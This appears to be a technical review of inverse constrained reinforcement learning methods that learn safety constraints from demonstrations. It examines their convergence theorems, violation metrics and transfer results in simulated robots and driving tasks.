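The update lowers a route's score in proportion to how much more often the learner takes it than the expert does. With the fully trained policy, nearly all of this reduction falls on the lion's bridge. The random policy lowers the scores of the bridge and the detour equally, so the detour's score falls about 8,000 times as much as it should. A poorly trained policy can also lead the update to penalize a route too little. If a dangerous shortcut takes skill to reach, the policy never gets there and the shortcut keeps its low learned cost.

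The error carries over to the next round, where the policy must train under a constraint that wrongly penalises the detour while its critic and multiplier are still adjusted to the old constraint. If the inner loop is again too short, the next trajectories will be wrong in a new way. Yue and colleagues describe ICRL as a three-level optimisation with interdependent variables, here the constraint, the multiplier and the policy. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a project account of the simplified method of Hugessen and colleagues, suggests that this problem may be harder to solve than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

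An experiment in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues fits this account. When they added a moderate amount of random noise to the movements of simulated robots, two of the methods learned stricter constraints, which lowered their violation rates. Noise pushes the learner off its path, so the classifier's training data includes more places where the expert never went. This can also lead the classifier to forbid harmless places.

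**Reusing old trajectories.** Making several constraint updates per round of policy training creates a mismatch by design, because after the first update the trajectories come from a policy that trained under an older constraint. The step weights that Anwar and colleagues use to correct for this are

ω(s, a) = ζ_new(s, a) / ζ_old(s, a)

If the score of a step falls from 0.8 to 0.4, its weight is 0.5, because a policy under the new constraint should take that step less often. The correction assumes that the old policy was fully trained under the old constraint, so it does not account for an inner loop that stopped early. It also cannot add trajectories that the old policy never produced.

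The derivation also treats the steps of a run as independent and assumes that the normalising constant Z barely changes. If the score of every step in a 200-step run falls by 1%, the run should keep 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of its former weight before normalisation, but treating the steps as independent gives each one a weight of 0.99.

**Stopping early.** Both approximations get worse as the constraint moves. Anwar and colleagues therefore end the constraint updates when an estimate of the KL divergence between the old and new policies passes a limit of 10 in the forward direction or 2.5 in the reverse direction. With ω(τ) for the product of a run's step weights and ω̄ for its average, the paper's bounds are

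- forward: 2 log ω̄
- reverse: average of (ω(τ) − ω̄) · log ω(τ), divided by ω̄

The forward bound cannot be right as printed, because a KL divergence is never negative, but 2 log ω̄ is negative whenever the average weight is below 1. This happens when an update makes the constraint stricter on the sampled runs. If half of the runs keep a weight of 1 and the other half fall to 0.1, the forward divergence is about 0.55, but the formula gives −1.2. The reverse bound does hold, so detecting updates that tighten the constraint quickly depends on it.

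Anwar and colleagues ran an ablation on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for distance in either direction. Moving backwards is easier, but the true constraint forbids going back further than x = −3. They tested the method with both the weights and early stopping, with each alone, and with neither, varying the number of constraint updates per round and averaging over five seeds. They concluded that both are important to the method's success.

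That supports the idea that the two updates can destabilise each other, though the results are curves for one robot with one position limit. The experiment also varied only the constraint update. Varying the length of the inner loop, which trains the policy, would have tested more directly how much harm a half-trained policy does.

Another way to stabilize the constraint is to fit it to the trajectories of every earlier policy instead of just the latest, as Kim and colleagues do. If the learner tried a dangerous route in round 2, that attempt still counts as evidence against the route in round 9. The drawback is that the aimless wandering of early policies keeps counting too.

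### What Theorem 3.1 guarantees

With all these interacting errors, it is not obvious that alternating between the two updates leads anywhere. Kim and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.1 that it does under certain conditions. Let N be the number of rounds and T the number of steps in a run (the paper uses T for both in places). In round i, the constraint player picks a cost cᵢ and the constrained learner responds with a policy πᵢ. The constraint player's score for any cost c is

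ℓᵢ(c) = (J(πᵢ, c) − J(π_E, c)) / T

where J is now an undiscounted total over T steps. Its average regret, R̄, is how much higher its average score would have been if it had used the best single cost function in every round. According to the theorem, at least one of the N constraints produces a policy π with

J(π, c\*) − J(π_E, c\*) ≤ R̄ · T and J(π, r) ≥ J(π_E, r)

The proof of the safety part is short:

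1. The best single cost function scores at least as well as c\*, provided c\* is in the class that the constraint player searches. The average of J(πᵢ, c\*) − J(π_E, c\*) over all rounds is therefore at most R̄ · T plus the average of J(πᵢ, cᵢ) − J(π_E, cᵢ).
2. In each round the learner's budget is the expert's own cost, J(π_E, cᵢ). An exact constrained learner stays within it, so the last average is zero or negative and can only help.
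3. If the average true excess is at most R̄ · T, at least one round has an excess no larger than that.

The reward part holds because the expert always meets its own budget, so the best policy within that budget earns at least as much reward as the expert.

With T = 1,000 and an average regret of 0.01, the policy may incur up to 10 more units of true cost per run than the expert. Under a hard constraint the expert's cost is zero, so the policy's true cost is at most 10. For standard algorithms of the kind Kim and colleagues assume, average regret shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. Ignoring constants, the bound allows an excess cost of about 320 after ten rounds and takes a million rounds to fall to 1. Their experiments used 10 or 20 rounds, so the bound does little to explain their good results.

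An inexact learner weakens the guarantee. Let η now stand for the largest amount by which the learner exceeds its budget in any round, J(πᵢ, cᵢ) − J(π_E, cᵢ) ≤ η. The average in step 1 is then at most η instead of zero, so the bound becomes

J(π, c\*) − J(π_E, c\*) ≤ R̄ · T + η

The buffer that Kim and colleagues add to the budget early in training has the same effect. If it started at 20 and fell steadily to zero, it would add about 10 to the average excess. Oscillation of the multiplier λ also contributes to η. The reward guarantee also requires an exact learner, because a policy that falls short of the best reward within budget may earn less than the expert.

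Step 1 fails if c\* is outside the class. If the closest function in the class differs from c\* by up to κ per step, the bound grows by 2κT, which is 20 for κ = 0.01 and T = 1,000. Functions of position alone cannot represent a speed limit. A neural network is more likely to represent c\* closely, but the regret analysis assumes a convex class, and the functions a given network can represent generally do not form one. In practice, Kim and colleagues fit the network by regression, with a target of 1 for the learner's data and −1 for the expert's.

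*ILCL* uses the same kind of game but searches over logical formulas, and it cites earlier work for the details of convergence. A set of formulas isn't convex either, so an analysis that relies on convexity doesn't necessarily apply.

The theorem guarantees that one of the N constraints is good, but not necessarily the last. For example, if the true excess is zero in the first nine rounds and 100 in the tenth, the average is 10, which satisfies a bound of 10 even though the final policy is terrible. The pseudocode chooses the best constraint on validation data, but checking which policy is safest would require the hidden cost c\*. A random mixture of all N policies would meet the bound on average, but some runs would use the bad policies, as with the mixture in the inner loop.

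Newer methods make the last policy reliable for a single constrained problem. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) makes the weight on cost depend directly on the size of the current violation, and its final policy is not a mixture of earlier ones. For problems small enough to store in a table, the error of its subproblem solver shrinks in proportion to 1/K over K steps. Using this method as the inner loop of ICRL could reduce η, but it wouldn't make the last learned constraint more reliable, because it doesn't address the constraint player's regret.

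Kim and colleagues also report their method's results after one round and after ten. They compare it with an adaptation of Chou and colleagues' method that gathers high-reward trajectories and fits the constraint only once. The reward and true cost columns give the learner's total minus the expert's, averaged over three seeds.

| Task and method | Error in the constraint | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
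| Position limit, round 1 | 0.052 | −569 | −270 |
| Position limit, round 10 | 0.000 | +72 | −134 |
| Position limit, single fit | 0.311 | −385 | +1,958 |
| Speed limit, round 1 | 0.249 | −12 | +244 |
| Speed limit, round 10 | 0.006 | +47 | +22 |
| Speed limit, single fit | 0.246 | +28 | +135 |

Repeating the two updates clearly helped, so the feedback between them does not have to be harmful. However, both constraints were linear, which leaves few ways for errors to go undetected. The single-fit baseline also replaces the original sampling procedure and solver, so its poor results are weak evidence about the original method.

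On the speed task, the agent still incurred more true cost than the expert after ten rounds, although the learned constraint was almost exact. The constrained learner may have been slightly over budget, or the tiny error in the constraint may have been enough to cause the excess. The true limit is 0.75, and an agent that earns more reward by going faster will run as close to the learned limit as it can. If the learned limit were 0.756, an agent running at 0.755 would satisfy the learned constraint but break the true one at every step.

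## How often is the true constraint broken during and after training?

The main papers on ICRL count different things when they measure constraint violations. For example, an agent that always runs slightly over the speed limit breaks the true constraint at every step, while an agent that makes one short sprint and then slows down breaks it at only a few. Some researchers would score the two as equally unsafe, and others would score them very differently.

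### What the papers count

Anwar and colleagues count violations per time step in the nominal environment but measure reward in their test environment, where the first violation ends the episode.

The benchmark by Liu and colleagues reports the share of trajectories that contain any violation and the "feasible reward", which is what the agent earns before its first violation. Some captions instead describe feasible reward as the reward from trajectories without violations, but one method broke the constraint in every run of one task and still has a positive feasible reward there, which fits only the first definition.

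In their tests of SafeQIL, Papadopoulos and Vouros report the total true cost of an episode, so a long violation counts for more than a short one.

Suppose a robot crosses a forbidden line at step 100 of a 1,000-step run and stays past it. Its violation rate is about 90% per time step and 100% per trajectory. If the episode ended at the first violation, the per-step rate would be 1%. Converting one figure into another requires the individual trajectories, so averaging results across papers that measure violations differently would be meaningless.

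Each point on a training curve shows the policy's violation rate at that moment, not the total number of violations so far. If the rate per step falls in a straight line from 0.5 to zero over four million steps, the agent commits a million violations along the way. In both papers, all the violations during training took place in simulators.

### The 2021 training curves

Anwar and colleagues tracked violations during training on three tasks. In LapGridWorld, an agent is meant to sail clockwise around a rectangular track and collect rewards from golden tiles. An agent given only the reward instead steps back and forth on one tile, which earns more than the expert's laps. The other two tasks use the simulated robots HalfCheetah, with 18 state variables, and Ant, with 113. Both have a position limit at x = −3.

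On all three tasks, ICRL and the GAIL-style baseline matched the expert's performance. The plain binary classifier did much worse. The curves average five training runs in LapGridWorld and ten for the robots, but the paper has no table of final violation rates.

The classifier's failure seems to come from combining this kind of classifier with Lagrangian policy training, though these results don't isolate a single cause. Each can work in other methods, since ICRL uses the same policy training and the GAIL-style baseline also learns by telling the expert's steps from the learner's.

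### The 2023 benchmark

ICRL did less well in the later benchmark, in which Liu and colleagues tested four methods on seven tasks. Five tasks use simulated robots with a limit on their position, including HalfCheetah with the same line at x = −3. In the remaining two, a car drives among traffic reconstructed from recordings of German highways. The car must stay below 40 m/s in the first of these and at least 20 metres from other cars in the second.

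The demonstrations came from PPO-Lagrangian agents trained with the true constraint. Liu and colleagues recorded these agents' runs and discarded any that contained a violation, so the standard demonstrations show none of the violations the agents committed.

The four methods are the GAIL-style penalty, the binary classifier, Anwar and colleagues' maximum-entropy ICRL, and the benchmark's own variational method, which learns a distribution over constraints instead of a single one. The table gives the percentage of test runs with a violation, then the average feasible reward. The number of test runs is 100 in the main text but 50 in the appendix tables.

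| Task | GAIL-style penalty | Binary classifier | Maximum entropy | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0 / 3,478 | 47 / 870 | 40 / 3,025 | 0 / 3,806 |
| Ant | 0 / 7,214 | 0 / 11,956 | 0 / 8,546 | 2 / 13,670 |
| Pendulum | 100 / 0.85 | 58 / 5.73 | 73 / 1.02 | 39 / 6.64 |
| Walker | 0 / 28 | 0 / 49 | 19 / 127 | 7 / 93 |
| Swimmer | 42 / 578 | 84 / 142 | 88 / 64 | 59 / 191 |
| Highway, speed | 14 / −19.1 | 33 / −0.3 | 31 / 1.0 | 24 / −0.9 |
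| Highway, distance | 19 / −17.0 | 33 / 3.8 | 41 / 2.2 | 31 / 4.6 |

The variational method had a lower violation rate than maximum-entropy ICRL on every task except Ant. Averaged over the seven tasks, its rate was 23%, compared with 42% for maximum-entropy ICRL. Even 23% is very high for a constraint that the demonstrators never broke.

The 40% violation rate for maximum-entropy ICRL on Half-Cheetah probably means that two of the five training seeds produced policies that always violate the constraint and three produced policies that never do, rather than that each policy violates it in about 40% of runs. Liu and colleagues compared this method with the variational one using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on 100 runs per training seed, and report an average p-value of 1.52 × 10⁻²³. The test gives that value when one method violates the constraint in all 100 runs and the other in none.

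A single policy trained this way would then have roughly a two-in-five chance of always being unsafe. The tiny p-value is also weak evidence about the training methods, because all 100 test runs use the same trained policy. If two failures fell at random among the two methods' ten training runs, both would belong to the same method 44% of the time.

An agent can have a low violation rate because it is bad at the task. A Walker episode ends when the robot loses its balance, so a robot that falls over early never reaches the forbidden region. Early falls may explain why the two methods with no violations on Walker also earned the least reward. On the highway, the GAIL-style method had the fewest violations but by far the worst reward. Its car also left the road much more often than the others, but leaving the road doesn't count as breaking the speed limit.

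Collisions don't count as violations either, unless the car first breaks the constraint under test. Liu and colleagues list the failure to prevent collisions as a main limitation of the methods, especially in the distance task.

They take the highway results as evidence that adding a penalty to the reward can produce a much worse driver. That conclusion is fair for the highway, but on Swimmer the same method had the lowest violation rate and the highest reward.

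The pendulum task shows how hard a precise boundary can be to learn. The agent balances a pole on a cart and earns 0.1 per step if the cart is to the right of zero, rising to 1 per step at x = −0.01. The true constraint forbids positions at or left of x = −0.015, so the best safe strategy keeps the cart inside a strip 0.005 wide. An agent that kept the pole balanced with the cart to the right of zero for all 100 steps would earn 10 without a violation, more than any of the four methods averaged.

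The benchmark also includes PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true cost, as a reference point for the four methods. Liu and colleagues conclude from the comparison that ICRL has plenty of room to improve on the highway. On some easier tasks, ICRL did better than PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost, which can happen because PPO-Lagrangian is an imperfect method.

Liu and colleagues also chose the highway limits partly by what this learner could manage. They rejected a 35 m/s speed limit because many cars in the recordings start out faster than that, which makes a violation unavoidable. A 60-metre gap would match the common two-second rule at 30 m/s, but under that constraint even the learner with the true cost kept leaving the road to make room. The published violation rates are therefore for constraints that the researchers had already found to be reasonably achievable.

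When they imposed the speed and distance limits together, violation rates stayed about the same but reward fell considerably.

A method can have a low violation rate without having learned the right constraint. On four small grid maps, the three methods other than the GAIL-style penalty mostly matched the expert's policy well, but the constraints they learned differed significantly from the true ones and were usually too large. Maximum-entropy ICRL and the variational method both include a term that favours small constraints, but Liu and colleagues found that it had little effect.

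They also acknowledge that a policy may break the true constraint even when the learned one is correct. The benchmark's violation rates combine errors from the learned constraint and from policy training, so we can't tell from the 88% rate on Swimmer which of the two to improve.

### Flawed demonstrations and noisy movement

To imitate the mistakes real demonstrators make, Liu and colleagues inserted random actions while generating the demonstrations, until 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained a violation.

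As that share grew, the learners violated the constraint significantly more often and earned less feasible reward. This is expected, since ICRL's training rule raises the score of every step the demonstrator took, including the forbidden ones. The GAIL-style method and the binary classifier were affected most. Maximum-entropy ICRL was the most robust, but it also got much worse at 80%.

A trajectory counts as flawed if it contains a single violating step, so 80% flawed trajectories could mean a much smaller share of flawed steps. Random actions also make the demonstrator worse at earning reward, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of the violations. ICRL treats a missed reward as a sign of a prohibition, so clumsy demonstrations could cause it to learn the wrong constraint even if they never broke the true one.

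In the other test, the researchers added random noise to the robot's state after every step, at levels of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The methods were generally robust until the noise reached about 0.1. The theory does not guarantee this robustness, because the likelihood formula that Anwar and colleagues use holds only when each action has a single possible outcome.

Two methods, maximum-entropy ICRL and the binary classifier, became safer with moderate noise because they learned stricter constraints. They were also the two with high violation rates on Half-Cheetah without noise, so stricter constraints could reduce their violations the most.

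### SafeQIL and newer comparisons

In 2026, Papadopoulos and Vouros compared SafeQIL with the older methods on harder tasks with human demonstrators. SafeQIL learns no explicit constraint. It evaluates each state separately, in line with their objection to evaluating a run as a whole.

It works on Q-values, which are estimates of the total future reward for taking an action in a given state. An agent that overestimates these values in unfamiliar places will be drawn to them, so SafeQIL caps them using the demonstrations:

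1. Take a state s from the agent's own experience and find the most similar demonstrated state.
2. Compute the value of what the demonstrator did there, Q_cap = r + γ · Q(next demonstrated state and action).
3. If the agent's estimate Q(s, a) is above Q_cap, add a training penalty of (1 − φ) · (Q(s, a) − Q_cap)², where φ is the estimated probability that s resembles the demonstrations.

For example, if Q is 12, the cap is 9 and φ is 0.2, the penalty is 0.8 × 3² = 7.2. If Q is 7, there is no penalty. The penalty thus lowers Q for unfamiliar states only when Q exceeds the cap.

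Papadopoulos and Vouros justify the cap with a theorem that actions outside the demonstrations can't be worth more than the demonstrated ones. The theorem requires each state to be classed as either safe or unsafe. They concede that it can fail when φ is a probability, as in their program, so in practice the cap is a heuristic.

The lookup in step 1 is also questionable. As printed, the formula picks the demonstrated state with the lowest cosine similarity, which is the least similar one. The intended measure is presumably cosine distance, but that also compares only the direction of two vectors, so it treats the positions (1, 1) and (10, 10) as identical.

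The training data for each task were 40 human demonstrations, all with zero cost. The earlier results on the navigation task, where ICRL was no safer than ordinary PPO, come from the same study. In its other three tasks, a point robot must stay within boundaries (Circle), a car presses buttons (Button) and a car pushes an object (Push). The table gives true cost per episode, then reward. SAC (soft actor-critic) is the unconstrained algorithm that SafeQIL builds on.

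| Method | Circle | Button | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 392 / 58.8 | 299 / 19.5 | 245 / 1.5 |
| ICRL, first settings | 178 / 28.4 | 222 / 0.3 | 203 / 0.0 |
| ICRL, second settings | 34 / 8.2 | 146 / −15.8 | 179 / 1.2 |
| Variational ICRL | 5 / 26.3 | 35 / −14.1 | 56 / −9.1 |
| Imitation with a GAIL-style reward | 34 / 11.9 | 98 / 0.1 | 88 / 0.8 |
| SafeQIL | 29 / 27.1 | 70 / −3.8 | 57 / −0.6 |
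| Human demonstrators | 0 / 24.3 | 0 / 14.1 | 0 / 7.5 |

SafeQIL had a lower true cost than ICRL on all three tasks, under either group of settings. On Circle, however, the variational method was much safer than SafeQIL at almost the same reward. On Button and Push, no method that learned from the demonstrations was both reasonably safe and good at the task. On Push, even unconstrained SAC earned only a fifth of the human reward, and the cost of a car that hasn't learned to push the object is weak evidence of whether it has learned the constraint.

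The study measures every method's improvement against SAC, which is unfair to ICRL because ICRL trains its policies with PPO. On Push, for example, ICRL with the first settings had 17% less cost than SAC but 36% less than PPO with matching settings. On Button, the reductions were 26% and 52%. The learned constraint therefore reduced cost more on these tasks than the comparison with SAC suggests, though costs were still about 200 per episode.

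The averages are also uncertain. SafeQIL's average cost of 70 on Button has a standard deviation of 73 over three training runs. In their *CRAX* benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues found that confidence intervals narrow quickly up to five runs and slowly after that, and they used ten.

Papadopoulos and Vouros tuned all of the learning methods to improve the balance between reward and true cost. For SafeQIL, they tried several values of one important coefficient on each task and selected a different value for some tasks. In a real application, someone with only safe demonstrations could not tune this way, because measuring the true cost requires knowing the constraint. Violation rates without such tuning would probably be higher.

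On the navigation task, the full SafeQIL method had a cost of 34.2. Removing only the penalty for being in unfamiliar states raised the cost to 45.0, close to the 49.2 of unconstrained SAC. Removing only the cap on Q-values lowered the average cost to 29.0, but results varied far more between training runs. So the penalty accounts for most of the safety gain, and the cap mainly makes training more consistent.

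Without the term that trains on demonstrated rewards, cost fell to 8.4 but reward dropped to −3.7, so this agent too was fairly safe because it achieved nothing.

The researchers repeated two tasks with up to eight times as many demonstrations and say that performance generally got worse, although one might expect more demonstrations to reduce violations.

| Demonstrations | SafeQIL, navigation | ICRL, navigation | SafeQIL, Push | ICRL, Push |
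|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 34 / 5.3 | 63 / 23.2 | 57 / −0.6 | 203 / 0.0 |
| 80 | 30 / 3.2 | 66 / 21.8 | 58 / −3.4 | 207 / 0.7 |
| 160 | 34 / 11.3 | 60 / 21.4 | 100 / −2.6 | 232 / −0.3 |
| 320 | 44 / 6.6 | 67 / 17.5 | 77 / −1.7 | 104 / −2.8 |

These figures again list cost before reward and use the first settings for ICRL. The pattern is less regular than the paper describes. On the navigation task, SafeQIL with 160 demonstrations matched its original cost and doubled its reward. The paper's claim of a steady decline relies on a measure that penalises variation between training runs, and there were only three runs. ICRL's cost on Push halved with the largest dataset, but its reward also fell.

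The table shows that more data did not reliably help. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect this is because the demonstrators' habits drifted between recording sessions, so the larger datasets contain different actions in nearly identical situations. They didn't test this explanation.

**Two ways around an obstacle.** An earlier study by the same researchers, *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025), found a more specific problem with varied demonstrations. It used a game in which the player tilts a board to roll a marble into a hole while keeping it out of a circle and above a line. Their method, SCOPIL, also uses a Lagrange multiplier, but to enforce similarity to the demonstrator instead of a limit on learned cost.

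| Method | Line violations per game | Circle violations per game | All violations per time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 1.11 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| ICRL | 0.52 | 1.02 | 0.10 |
| SCOPIL | 0.045 | 0.042 | 0.006 |

ICRL halved the line violations, but its agent entered the circle slightly more often than an agent with no constraint. The researchers attribute this to demonstrators passing the circle on either side, which led ICRL to learn a route in between that goes through the circle. If they are right, ICRL can learn to treat an obstacle as permitted when good demonstrations pass it on both sides.

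The test somewhat favours SCOPIL because every game began from a starting position in the demonstrations, where a method that copies the demonstrator should do well. SCOPIL's violations rose to 1.71 per game when the board had nine constraints instead of two.

*ILCL* also had fewer violations than earlier constraint-learning methods on four simulated tasks. Its rules concern order and timing, which a cost on individual state-action pairs can't express unless the state includes enough history, so this is not a close comparison with ordinary ICRL.

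### How many violations accumulate during training

Very few papers report how many violations an agent commits in total while it learns. Anwar and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Papadopoulos and Vouros all plot curves during training, but they mainly compare how well the agent performs at a given point or at the end.

Results from the marble game allow a rough estimate of violations during training. ICRL trained for eight million time steps, and its finished policy committed 0.10 violations per step. At that rate, it would have committed about 800,000 violations during training, or about a million if it had behaved like unconstrained SAC throughout. SCOPIL trained for one million steps, so its final rate of 0.006 would give 6,000 violations, though the true total must be higher if its early policies were less safe.

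The training measurements by Tomilin and colleagues come closer to a proper total. But they count only cost above a budget of 25 per episode, so an agent can enter a forbidden area in every episode without adding to the total. An equivalent measurement for ICRL would have to include every repetition of the inner loop.

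## Does a learned constraint keep an agent safe on a new task?

Most of the violation rates above come from agents doing the same task as the demonstrator. On a new task, a frozen constraint can forbid safe places that the original expert ignored but the new task requires, or permit dangerous places that nobody had a reason to enter before. The tests below change the reward or the robot's body but keep the physics of the environment the same unless stated otherwise.

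### One constraint, two new robots

Anwar and colleagues tested transfer by reusing the constraint learned on Ant with a point-shaped robot and an Ant with two disabled legs. The point robot earns reward for circling the origin at a distance of 10. About 40% of that circle lies beyond the true limit at x = −3, so following the reward takes the robot past the limit on every lap.

Only the agents trained under ICRL's constraint earned as much reward as an expert. The over-conservative constraints from the binary classifier and the GAIL-style method prevented violations, but agents trained under them earned less reward than an unconstrained agent, even though the unconstrained agent's test episodes end at its first violation.

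The GAIL-style method matched ICRL on the original Ant task, so the results there didn't show that the method's constraint forbade too much.

The number of violations alone is a poor measure of a transferred constraint, since a robot that never moves can also have zero. A fairer test compares the agent's reward with that of an agent trained on the new task under the true constraint. Low reward could still come from poor policy training, so it also helps to check directly how many safe states ĉ forbids.

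The point-robot result also depends on relearning the constraint from position alone, which is all the true limit depends on. A network that also received Ant's joint angles could have learned to forbid unfamiliar postures. A designer who doesn't know the true constraint may not know which inputs to keep.

### Pooling demonstrations from several tasks

Kim and colleagues reduce false prohibitions by learning one constraint from experts on K tasks. The tasks share the same dynamics and safety rules but have different rewards. In each round, K policy players each solve their own constrained problem under the current ĉ. A single constraint player then looks for the cost function c that maximises

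Σ over tasks k of [J(πₖ, c) − J(π_E,k, c)]

where π_E,k is the expert on task k.

Suppose a safe corridor is useless for task 1 but necessary for task 2. The task 1 expert never enters it, while the task 1 learner spends 1% of its time there. If task 1 were the only task, the constraint player would gain by forbidding the corridor. But the task 2 expert spends 10% of its time there. If ĉ forbids the corridor, the task 2 learner has to stay out, so its occupancy minus the expert's is −10%. This outweighs the 1% from task 1, so the constraint player does better by lowering the corridor's cost.

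The lion's bridge gets no such correction, because no expert crosses it on any task. Pooling demonstrations across tasks cannot show that a place is safe if none of the experts used it. Pooling can also reveal real prohibitions that a single task would miss, because different rewards lead learners to different places.

The algorithm as written also considers only constraints under which every demonstrated expert has a total cost of zero or less. If costs cannot be negative, this restriction alone rules out any cost in the corridor.

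### The ten-task maze

Kim and colleagues tested the method in AntMaze, a maze for a simulated four-legged robot. They let the robot pass through the walls but assigned a true cost of 1 to each step it spent inside one. The ten tasks had different goals in the rightmost column, and each had two possible starting positions on the left. The learner received demonstrations for all ten tasks but never interacted with the real maze.

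After one round, the learned policies matched the experts' average reward and violations across the tasks. Further rounds approximately recovered the whole maze, without most of the false walls that the single-task network had learned.

Learning ten separate constraints and then combining them didn't work, whether the researchers averaged the outputs or took the highest. A hypothetical example shows a likely reason. Suppose seven of the ten networks wrongly forbid a safe cell because their experts never used it. Its average score is 0.7, above the 0.5 threshold, so averaging treats it as a wall. If only four learners ran into a real wall and the other six networks score it near zero, its average is about 0.4 and averaging misses the wall. Taking the highest score keeps the real wall but also every false wall that any network learned.

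Pooled training instead compares the amounts of data. Given the regression targets of 1 for the learner and −1 for the expert, a network that can fit each cell separately does best to output

max(0, (learner samples − expert samples) / (learner samples + expert samples))

A cell's score exceeds 0.5 only if learner samples outnumber expert samples by more than three to one. A cell with 700 learner samples and 300 expert samples scores 0.4 and stays open, even if most of the experts never went there.

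The experiment is good evidence that pooling improves the constraint, but weaker evidence about training on a new task. All ten goals were in the training data, and Kim and colleagues didn't report a test on a new goal. The policy player was also much simpler than a typical constrained learner. It planned a route on a 10-by-10 grid, then used pretrained controllers that each moved the robot in one direction, so the robot didn't have to learn to walk while a Lagrange multiplier adjusted to the learned cost.

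### Guarantees on average over tasks

The theory does cover new tasks. Theorem 3.5 assumes that the training tasks and the new ones are independent draws from the same distribution. With high probability, at least one of the constraints from the N rounds of training then gives policies that satisfy

average of [J(π, c\*) − J(π_E, c\*)] ≤ (R̄ + 3ε) · T

average of [J(π, r) − J(π_E, r)] ≥ −2ε · T

Both averages are over all tasks in the distribution. T and R̄ are the run length and average regret from the single-task theorem, and ε is the error from seeing only K tasks. The theorem asks for a number of tasks of order

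K ≥ log(|F| / p) · (2T)² / ε²

where |F| is the number of candidate constraints and p is the probability that the guarantee fails.

For runs of 1,000 steps, 1,000 candidate constraints, ε = 0.1 and p = 5%, the proof's constants require about two billion tasks. Most of that comes from a factor of T², which the proof includes to estimate the total cost of a run to within ε. The theorem only uses an error of ε per step, so the factor can be dropped, and about 2,100 tasks are enough. With that many tasks, the bound still allows an average of 300 extra units of true cost and 200 units of lost reward per run. Reducing these to 30 and 20 takes about 210,000 tasks. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why ten tasks worked so well in the maze.

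The safety half of the proof also has a gap. A new task has no expert whose learned cost could serve as the budget, so the budget is zero. If an expert's total learned cost would have been −5, the learner can incur 5 units more than the expert and stay within budget. But the proof assumes that the learner's cost is no higher than the expert's. Unless every expert uses its whole budget, the bound needs an extra term for the unused part. If ĉ is exact, the learner in this example still satisfies the true constraint, but it is less cautious than the expert.

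An average is also a poor guide to any particular new task. If 99% of tasks have no extra cost and 1% have 1,000 units each, the average is 10, but a user who wants one of the rare tasks gets the full 1,000. If those tasks make up half of what the robot does after deployment, the average becomes 500. The theorem doesn't cover such a change in the distribution of tasks, nor does it limit violations while the agent is learning its new policy.

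### When the task reward is unknown

Kim and colleagues' method requires each task's reward to be known. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, infer the reward and the constraint together. Their method, transferable constraint learning (TCL), infers an overall reward from the demonstrations. It then splits that reward into a task reward and a remainder, and treats the remainder as a negative cost.

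There are many ways to split the expert's behavior between a task reward and a constraint, so the designer restricts the inputs of the task reward. In one test, a robot carries an object on a tray and must not let it tilt more than 15 degrees. The task reward may depend only on the positions of the tray and the goal. Within that limit, TCL searches for the task reward whose policy is closest to the expert's. Any behavior that position cannot explain, such as keeping the object upright, goes into the constraint. The designer therefore needs to know the inputs of the task reward instead of the reward itself. If the constraint also depended on position, part of it could end up in the task reward and be lost when that reward changes.

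On a new task, TCL limits the average cost per step to the highest learned cost of any demonstrated state-action pair. Because the limit applies to the average, a longer task doesn't exceed it just by having more steps. But one unusual demonstrated step can raise the limit for the whole task, and individual steps can exceed the limit as long as the average stays within it.

Jang and colleagues gave each method 32 demonstrations per task. They tested tray-carrying in 6,000 simulated environments with three kinds of object, half of them with random starts and goals. They also tested two other skills on 100 new curves each:

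- In wall-following, the robot had to keep its distance from a curved wall between 0.1 and 0.15.
- In wiping, it had to press on a curved surface with enough force.

TCL had the lowest violation rate per time step on all the new tests. In tray-carrying, it reached the goal with the object still upright up to 89.1% of the time. ICRL did about as well as two other constraint-learning methods when the starts and goals resembled the demonstrations, but all three did much worse with new objects. The largest reported gap between TCL and ICRL is 72%, with no indication of whether this means percentage points. A new object also moves differently on the tray, so the test changes the dynamics as well as the task.

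The researchers attribute ICRL's failures to constraints that still contain part of the old task. For example, if every demonstrated goal is on the right, the learner explores places on the left that the expert ignores, and the constraint assigns those places a higher cost. When a new goal is on the left, the constraint pushes the robot away from it. In a separate test with 100 reaching environments, the constraint from TCL had almost no correlation with the true task reward, while those from the other methods were strongly correlated with it.

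The GAIL-style method had no violations in the 2021 transfer test, but it had high violation rates in wall-following and wiping. So a method that forbids too much on one new task can be unsafe on another.

TCL also worked on a real robot arm, which learned from demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and then carried a T-shaped one. During training, a motorised mechanism picked the object up again whenever it tilted by more than 90 degrees or left the workspace. The need for this suggests that the robot broke the 15-degree limit while learning, which did no harm because dropping the object had little consequence. Jang and colleagues don't report how often the robot broke the limit.

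### When the demonstrators want different things

Pooling becomes harder if nobody has recorded which expert was pursuing which goal. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* addresses this with a method called MOCI. It assumes that experts come in K types with different preferences but the same hard constraints. The method alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate how likely each trajectory is to have come from each type of expert.
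2. Update each type's preferences, then add a forbidden state if doing so makes the whole mixture of trajectories sufficiently more likely.

The test data were 20 unlabelled trajectories, ten from an expert that preferred grass and ten from one that preferred rocks. Both experts had to avoid water. On a 5-by-5 grid, the mean squared error of MOCI's constraint was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for the maximum-likelihood search and 0.36 for ICRL. If each cell is labelled 0 or 1, these errors correspond to about 0.7, 6 and 9 wrong cells out of 25. MOCI was about 13 times as fast as ICRL.

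Modelling two types of expert doesn't seem to explain this improvement. In an ablation over 50 sets of demonstrations, the error was 0.0233 with two types and 0.0267 with one, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. The improvement may come from learning the reward, which MOCI does even when it assumes a single type. The baselines rely on a reward given in advance, and if that reward doesn't match what the experts want, they will mistake preferences for prohibitions.

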